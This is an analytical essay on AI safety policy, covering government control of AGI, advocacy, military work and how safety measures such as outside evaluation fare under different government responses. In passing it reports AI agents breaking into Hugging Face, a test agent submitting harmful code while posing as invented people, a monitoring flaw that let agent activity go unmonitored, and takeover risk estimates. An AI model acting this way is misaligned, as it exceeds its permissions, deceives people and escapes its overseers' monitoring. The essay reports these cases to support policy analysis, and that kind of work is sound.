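In March 2025, *Whether governments will control AGI is important* described conversations with many alignment researchers, some certain that governments would intervene too late to matter and others equally certain that they would act in time. The post suggested that control might begin informally, with a couple of officials visiting each laboratory and asking to follow its progress. It also argued that export law was broad enough for the government to threaten developers at short notice. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department made such a threat, although its legal theory was doubtful. The prediction was a good one from a writer who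 admitted to knowing little about government or law.

The argument rules out a plan in which one company wins in private and settles the world's future before any government reacts. Influence inside a company could still be useful. A government that seized a project would inherit its models, its tests and perhaps some of its staff, so it would matter how carefully the company had worked. And in early December 2026, companies were still making most of the decisions about how to train their models.

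### Researchers already write about states

The claim that researchers ignore governments is hard to reconcile with their publications. Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, co-created the 2013 race model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how heads of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, his review of the MAIM proposal, that a country facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war. Amadori himself co-wrote *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which is almost entirely about the behaviour of states.

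According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, researchers and policy analysts warned for years that AI models would matter to national security, and proposed many ways for governments to respond. Legislators failed to act in time, so the White House had to improvise. On this account, the neglect between researchers and politicians was mostly on the politicians' side.

AI company employees have also started to ask the state for help. In 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 of them had signed a statement asking the United States to help pace AI progress. They evidently don't think their employers can decide the outcome alone.

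### Is technical work useful whoever is in charge?

Researchers can also reply that a government project would need their methods as much as a company does, because an army that can't control its own AI is in danger too.

Amadori rejects this because he thinks all alignment work also makes AI more capable. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots better at doing what users asked, but also more useful and, in his view, more able to do dangerous things. He expects the same from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Engineers can measure capability automatically and improve it at machine speed, whereas judging whether a change makes a model safer takes slow human thought.

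This is a serious warning about some research, but it does not apply to all research. Tests of whether a model can design a pathogen and methods for checking where a chip is do little to improve models.

*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024) raises a harder objection. The usual alignment methods encourage some answers and discourage others, and they work with whatever values the trainer chooses. An army could use them to make a model better at writing cyberweapons or propaganda. So technical work can reduce the risk of accidents under any owner, but it can't make the owner's intentions good. A model that reliably obeys a president will also obey an unlawful order unless someone has trained it to refuse.

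### Who should do the political work?

The case for a division of labour is that a gifted mathematician may be a poor lobbyist, and most safety researchers have no experience of defence ministries. Even Winga, who would like nearly all of them to stop their research and warn the public, tells them to give advice only within their expertise and keep out of party politics. He thinks the Department of War's attacks on Anthropic as "woke" show what happens to experts who ignore this advice. Amadori doubts that insiders can do much either, because he expects an official who asks for an expensive slowdown without broad public support to lose their job.

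But dividing the labour helps only if enough people do the political work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that too few do. It cites an estimate that AI safety has about 45 non-technical organisations with roughly 500 people. Only about a fifth of those people mainly do advocacy, trying to persuade policymakers and the public. For the United States, it cites a 2025 count by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

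Both men have an interest in the conclusion, because they ran organisations that do this kind of work and Green-Lowe's had failed to get the funding it needed. CeSIA's head tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He would like the United States to have one advocate for each researcher, or perhaps three. If the total stayed the same, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to reach one for each researcher, and about 138 to reach three. Both numbers are small compared with the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists who worked on the European Union's digital policy in 2025.

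None of these figures separates work on armies and intelligence agencies from work on topics like company safety standards, so they can't show whether researchers neglect hard power in particular. Figures for funding are even scarcer. CeSIA's head suspects that funders prefer research because a failed study only wastes effort, while failed advocacy can leave a country with worse laws.

He also has evidence that the advocates who do meet officials often avoid the subject. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, because the groups feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own. This is one person's account of one document, but he also admits that his own think tank once removed the page about risks from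 its website.

On this evidence, the charge of neglect is mostly wrong about writing on governments, which the field has done a lot of, but largely right about talking to them, which has received much less effort.

More advocates might still achieve little. The post cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted people's attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. CeSIA's head concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people. The result is also a reason for researchers to stay in the laboratory, since one meeting with a minister's adviser would probably change almost nothing.

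Technical results can sometimes persuade officials faster than advocacy can. CeSIA's head concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model, and the White House meeting that followed, may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. But he found that officials did not go on to consider other risks, and many still asked him whether it was all hype. Someone still had to explain to them what Mythos implied about later models.

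Some technical researchers also think politics determines much of the danger. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if roughly ten people in each company work on safety measures, as he thinks is the case today. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he first estimated 7% and later 19%. The size of that revision shows that these numbers are guesses, but even the later estimate implies that the agreement and slowdown would cut the risk by more than half.

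### AGI realism and its critics

Some people think engaging with states on their own terms would be the greater mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* ends with a position he called "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must take the dangers seriously enough to avoid mishandling the technology. Critics who study international relations object mainly to the first two claims.

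Aschenbrenner's critics point out that better technology often fails to win wars. The United States had an enormous technical advantage in Afghanistan but withdrew in 2021, because it was only willing to commit a limited part of its strength. Superintelligence would matter most in an all-out war with China, and preparing for that war could make it more likely. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that a superintelligence would let even a country that commits little win easily. But that would require a decisive strategic advantage, which nuclear weapons may rule out.

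The critics also deny that governments must treat everything about AI as a threat. International relations scholars call the process by which leaders come to treat an issue as a matter of security "securitisation", and stress that leaders have some choice about it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, for example, argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945. American leaders discussed using them in the Korean War but hardly considered it in the Gulf War of 1991. AI researchers could similarly urge governments to worry about stolen model weights or the open release of a dangerous model, without presenting every advance in AI as a loss for rival countries.

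This is the most useful part of the critique, because it lets researchers talk to security officials without accepting the whole story of an AI race. But officials can draw a broad conclusion from a narrow warning, and researchers have little control over whether they do.

An American lead doesn't guarantee stability either. Other countries may join forces against a dominant power, or hurry to build their own AI to avoid depending on it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that Anthropic's position is contradictory, because slowing AI down would require cooperation with China, yet the company wants to deny China advanced chips. The two policies aren't strictly incompatible, since the superpowers restricted trade with each other during the Cold War and still signed arms treaties. But each policy makes it harder to win support for the other.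 The paper also argues that talk of a race encourages the government to review and license American AI. Many safety advocates would welcome licensing, but a system designed to help beat China might not test for the dangers that worry them.

### Can warnings backfire?

Telling a government that AGI would be powerful is different from telling it that AGI might escape control. An official who hears only the first message has a reason to want AGI before anyone else gets it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* treats the two messages as separate efforts and asks whether researchers should tell governments about AGI's power at all, since state control could reduce the number of AGI projects but also concentrate power.

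Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that raising awareness backfires when people have no concrete proposals to support, because they then do things that make the problem worse, such as founding new AI companies. OpenAI is the usual example, since fear of AI in the wrong hands helped inspire it. CeSIA's head partly agrees, but thinks advocates now have plenty to ask for, such as enforcement of the European Union's rules for frontier models.

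A warning can also harm whoever gives it. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 21* that Anthropic had worked harder than any other developer to tell Washington why its model was dangerous, so when officials wanted to single out a company in June, Anthropic was the easiest to see as a security problem. Saunders accepts that the jailbreak triggered the order. If this theory is right, other companies have learned to say less about the dangers of their models. It is plausible but hard to test with one case, especially as Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War.

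### Working with the military

The 2024 post on recent safety developments compares military AI to a one-way mirror. It predicts that public research will continue, as cryptography research did in the late twentieth century, and that the armed forces will use the public's discoveries while keeping what they build secret. Researchers without security clearances would then lose their influence over the most advanced systems.

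Much of this fits the Department of War's later use of Claude, which Anthropic couldn't observe. But the post was too gloomy in declaring that public safety advocates would no longer be invited to the table. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, still helped test Fable's safeguards in 2026.

The best case for helping a military is that it will buy AI anyway. If a researcher discovers that a targeting system mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, her work could save lives even if she opposes the war. The best case against helping is that her involvement makes the system look safer than it is. If the army ignores her findings, secrecy rules may prevent her from saying so. Winga similarly accuses companies' safety teams of making a race they can't stop look respectable.

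Which of these arguments applies depends on whether the researcher can refuse, publish, or report to someone outside the chain of command. If she can do none of these, she may mainly reassure people. But if every safety researcher stayed away, armies and companies would keep building AI with fewer people looking for mistakes. Winga's boycott would make sense only if it freed people to give warnings that led to a ban fairly soon.

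### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some critics reject the premise that AGI is near. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, if AGI means one system that exceeds people at every mental task. He argues that computers don't care about anything, so although AI can help an army observe and act, people still have to supply the goals and values that guide its decisions. He suspects that talk of AGI survives because it attracts investment to AI companies, supports safety rules that would burden their smaller competitors, and helps defence contractors sell weapons.

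His own list of dangers is more ordinary and includes commanders who expect too much from AI and stumble into long wars, officers who forget how to think without it, and a financial crash if investors lose faith.

The AI Now Institute also doubts that AGI is close. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. *AI as Normal Technology* presents the milder view that AI will transform society, but as a normal technology and without becoming a superintelligence.

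The survey gives much less support to Lindsay than to AI Now. "Unlikely" is a weaker claim than "approximately zero", the question covered only current approaches, and the answers predate the models of 2026. An AI also doesn't have to care about anything to do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a task and the skill to pursue it.

These critics still give researchers reasons to study governments. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI carries a "veneer of inevitability" that gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Critics of AGI realism fear that the same talk will make governments do too much. In 2026 the Trump administration did both, leaving general safety rules to voluntary promises while using emergency powers against a single company.

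Fear of a rival's breakthrough could also cause an attack even if Lindsay is right and no breakthrough is coming. People who think superintelligence is a myth therefore have as much reason as anyone to care what security officials hear about it.

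## Which safety measures survive which government responses?

Safety researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing whether AI development will stay in a competitive market or move into a state project. Some safety measures would be useful under almost any government response, but others work only while a developer can refuse a customer, or while outsiders can examine its models.

The table rates how each of six government responses would affect seven safety measures. "Helps" and "hinders" refer to how likely a measure is to be adopted and succeed, and "shifts" means someone else has to carry it out. The ratings are judgements, and several could change under a different administration.

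| Measure | Open competition | Military procurement | Emergency orders | State takeover | Sabotage | Enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Mixed: money but little time | Helps with reliability | Mixed: may gain time, can exclude foreign staff | Shifts to the state project | Hinders: damages models, encourages secrecy | Helps: more time |
| Outside evaluation | Mixed: needs the developer's consent | Shifts to military testers | Mixed: more demand, fewer foreign evaluators | Blocks, unless evaluators have clearance | Hinders: developers admit fewer outsiders | Helps, shifts partly to inspectors |
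| Developers' usage limits | Mixed: customers can switch | Blocks, shifts to Congress | Shifts to officials | Shifts to officials | Little effect | Shifts to member states |
| Protection of model weights | Mixed: too little investment | Helps: buyer demands security | Little effect | Helps, shifts to security agencies | Mixed: more need, but MAIM relies on weak spots | Mixed: still needed, but inspectors need access |
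| Incident reporting | Hinders: reports can embarrass the company | Mixed: may become secret | Mixed: officials can demand reports but scare companies | Shifts inside government | Mixed: more need, less trust | Helps: becomes a duty |
| Voluntary pauses | Hinders: rivals carry on | Hinders: buyer wants new models quickly | Shifts to officials | Shifts to officials | Mixed: rivals may force a delay | Helps, shifts to member states |
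| Verification research | Hinders: few buyers | Little effect | Little effect | Mixed: more money, less openness | Mixed: more need, less cooperation | Helps: inspectors depend on it |

### Alignment and verification research

Alignment research is useful under more of these responses than any other measure, because every owner of a powerful model needs the model to work as intended. But if a government took over AI development and its project discovered a better way to detect deception in a model, it might keep the method secret, and other developers would go on using worse ones. Researchers who expect their work to become classified therefore have a reason to publish general safety methods early.

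An enforced agreement would give alignment researchers more time but might restrict some of their work. The MIRI draft limits research into better general training methods, and some alignment techniques are also training methods. Its inspectors would need a way to approve the safety work without also allowing the research the agreement was meant to stop.

Verification research has few customers in a competitive market, since no company earns money by proving that a rival isn't training a secret model. It becomes essential once states want an agreement. A government could pay for the research after a takeover, but its rivals might suspect that a method developed in secret contained a back door. Researchers from several countries can avoid some of that suspicion by developing and testing the methods openly before anyone needs them.

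Delaney recommends both kinds of research whatever one thinks of MAIM, and also advises drawing the US government's attention to AI risks so that it monitors and regulates domestic AI research more closely. This last recommendation is riskier because such warnings can backfire.

### Usage limits and voluntary pauses

A developer can limit how its AI is used only if it is free to turn down customers. In a competitive market, it can forbid some uses and accept the lost sales. The Department of War's "any lawful use" clause removes that choice for developers who want its contracts. If the government took over the developers, no independent supplier would be left to refuse, and only a law or an agreement between states could set limits that bind the government.

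AI companies sometimes pause development briefly and voluntarily despite competition. OpenAI temporarily slowed model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and said the incident had caused great cost and delay to its research. A company has a commercial reason to stop when its own systems are breaking into other companies, but much less reason to stop for a hypothetical danger, especially if its competitors continue.

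An emergency order can pause a release, but the June order left Anthropic's American staff free to use the restricted models internally. Under a government takeover, officials would decide about internal use too, and a company's own rules for pausing would be only advice. Developers could make that advice easier for officials to adopt by writing down which test results should stop a training run, what has to be fixed and who should approve a restart.

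### Security and the deterrence strategy

Protecting model weights is the safety measure governments can help with most. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that, with private money, developers could reach level three of the five-level security scale in about a year and level four in two to three years. Level five, which is meant to stop the best-funded states, would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. Governments can also run deeper background checks than companies can, but overly strict checks slow research and deter talented people.

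The same work surveys experts on what they would do first. The researchers interviewed five people to help draw up an initial list of 60 projects. They then held a workshop with 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society), who added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

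To emphasise the most important projects, the researchers converted the five ratings into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points before averaging them. They calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing a project's importance by the effort it needed, then by one more than the number of similar efforts already under way.

A national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, with 46.89 points. It would set out how the United States would respond, for example with sanctions, if another state stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. Sharing threat intelligence with AI developers ranked second with 46.75, and rules for what AI agents may access ranked third with 46.00. The deterrence strategy scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness, which left it outside the top ten on that measure. A free online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29.

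The strategy's first place is less secure than it sounds. Assuming everyone gave whole-number ratings, its average of 46.89 means that nine of the 14 people rated it and four of them gave it a 5. Had one of those four given it a 4, its average would have been 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh. The raters also disagreed about it more than about most projects.

The case for prioritizing methods of auditing AI companies' security is stronger. They scored 36.83 for importance and 1.74 for cost-effectiveness. The second score was below only the resource hub's, but the published cost-effectiveness list omits them because they already appear on the importance list. These results call for some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits and tests to AI developers and helped design the survey. RAND, which co-produced the survey, had independent reviewers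 check for bias. The survey also covers only security, so it can't show whether auditing should come before alignment research or a pause.

The top-ranked strategy also conflicts with MAIM, so a government can't fully pursue both. The strategy is meant to discourage attacks on American AI projects, whereas MAIM works only if such attacks remain possible. Delaney lists a commitment to severe retaliation as a policy for people who favor an American race over MAIM. People who favor MAIM would instead leave projects easier to sabotage.

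Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that publicly naming AI sites as strategic assets could show an enemy what to attack. They suggest a detailed secret policy for officials and a shorter public warning. That would preserve flexibility, but a vague warning might leave a rival unsure whether a small cyberattack would bring sanctions or a much harsher response.

### Who hears about failures?

Incident reporting works best when companies can report a failure without helping competitors or risking punishment. Gekker and colleagues propose an information-sharing centre for AI like those in finance and energy. It would collect reports of near misses as well as attacks, control who sees sensitive details, and give legal protection to companies that report in good faith.

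After the June order, developers may worry that the office receiving a report could also take their product off the market. To reduce a similar fear among pilots, the United States has them report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details, rather than to the regulator that can suspend their licences. Developers could likewise report minor AI failures to a centre that has no power to withdraw their products. The centre would still have to pass on reports of immediate danger, and companies should know in advance which dangers count as immediate.

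Military use makes incident reporting harder, because an incident on a classified system may be secret even if the same model is sold publicly. The military could remove the operational details and warn other users about the technical fault. Otherwise, a hospital could keep using the model without knowing about a fault the military had already found.

Outside evaluation can find failures that the developer has missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually inside the company's offices. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one software setting made one system misclassify an agent's activity, so the agent was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought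 this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

That trial is good evidence that access helps, but it was small. In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

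In a competitive market, evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can strongly influence an assessment's scope, timing and publication. Few groups could replace an evaluator that a developer turned away. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous assessments.

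Foreign evaluators are in an even weaker position. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Similar American organisations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It isn't clear why Anthropic changed its practice, so the June order may not have been the cause.

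Ticong reports that the institute had recently recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and posed as invented people to win a maintainer's approval, but a human rejected the code. If the institute tested the next model only after release, it could still find such behaviour, but the model would already have launched without any changes to its safeguards based on those tests.

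### A laboratory's research becomes classified

Suppose eight outside evaluators work permanently inside an American laboratory. They publish a detailed report every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. The developer can remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators control the rest of the text and say whether anything missing affects their conclusions. Serious concerns go to a senior safety official, then to the board, and to a government body if the company fails to act.

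The government then takes over the laboratory and classifies its research on training and monitoring. The company can no longer decide who sees this work, so the evaluators lose most of their access on the first day. Evaluators without clearance might be able to enter a secure US facility, but they would have to hand over their electronic devices and stay with an escort, and they couldn't examine the classified research.

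US clearances normally go only to citizens, so two British members of the team have to leave. Investigators look into the other six members' finances, foreign contacts and travel, and may use a polygraph. If this takes six months, the team misses two quarterly reports, and any model the laboratory trains in the meantime gets no outside scrutiny.

The evaluators who pass may learn more than before. They could study intelligence about attempts to steal the model, and officials might worry less about leaks to commercial rivals. But the government now decides what the evaluators can publish, and anyone who reveals classified findings without permission risks prison. The evaluators might even need approval to say they had left out something important.

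They would also need someone new to hear their concerns, because the board may have lost its power and the government body that was the last step in the old process may now run the project. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees are the most obvious replacements, since they already receive complaints about secret programmes. But they would need their own technical staff to judge whether a model was deceiving its testers.

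A laboratory that expected this could help several evaluators, preferably from more than one organisation, get security clearances in advance. Its government contracts could guarantee the evaluators continued access and let them report directly to Congress. Money for the evaluations should come from outside the agency running the project, because that agency could otherwise end an unwelcome inquiry by cancelling the evaluators' contract.

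The contract could also require a short quarterly public summary that always covers the same measures, such as how many safeguards the team tested, how many failed and how many of those the laboratory had repaired. These totals would reveal little about how to copy the model, but would show whether unrepaired failures were accumulating. The evaluators should be free to announce that they have quit, even if they can't say why in public, so that Congress could ask them in private.

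Secrecy and scrutiny would still conflict. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that wider access increases the risk of leaks, including by evaluators who carry knowledge from one company to another. Security clearances and supervised rooms reduce that risk while still letting some outsiders take part. But cleared evaluators can't replace the many researchers who would have read a full public report and noticed something the evaluators missed.

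### Emergency speed and due process

An emergency order can protect people only if it comes before the harm, but a rushed order may be based on a mistake. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Media UK, contrasts the June order with export controls on chips, which governments generally announce in advance so that companies can prepare. Mayer Brown notes that the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A similar order could therefore remove some of the people best able to fix the fault that prompted it.

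Evaluators who already work inside the company could ease this conflict. Charnock and colleagues expect them to speed up investigations, because they would know the systems and have legal agreements in place. In June, such a team might have reproduced the reported jailbreak and tried it on other models the same afternoon. Officials could still have issued the order before the team finished, then used its findings to decide whether to keep the order.

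This role could damage the evaluators' work if employees came to see them as government informants. Staff might stop mentioning small problems over lunch, and hearing about those problems is one of the advantages of having evaluators on site. A written threshold for contacting officials would help, as would telling the company at the same time as officials, unless the delay or warning could cause harm.

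### When officials have other priorities

Most of these arrangements need an official willing to adopt them. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, by Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests how to work without such an official. It points to the change between Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and the Paris AI Action Summit in early 2025, where JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

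She advises making a better case to officials and the public, and looking for policies that serve goals the government already has. A government that wants growth may fund AI for vaccine development, which could also help against engineered pathogens. A government worried about foreign threats may pay for a team that tests AI capabilities. Even officials who doubt the extreme risks have reason to prepare for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

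Whittlestone insists that the other benefit must be genuine. If an advocate promotes a safety rule as a way to beat China and the rule then slows American developers, officials have good reason to distrust the next proposal. Protecting model weights fits this advice well because security agencies already want it. Reliability testing for military systems also fits well. A voluntary pause is much harder to present this way to a government that thinks it is in a race.

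For measures that currently lack support, she recommends preparing proposals for when interest returns, perhaps after an incident. The evaluators' contract could be one such proposal. Lawyers could draft the access clause and the public summary now, and a laboratory could rehearse a quarter in which half its evaluators suddenly lost access.
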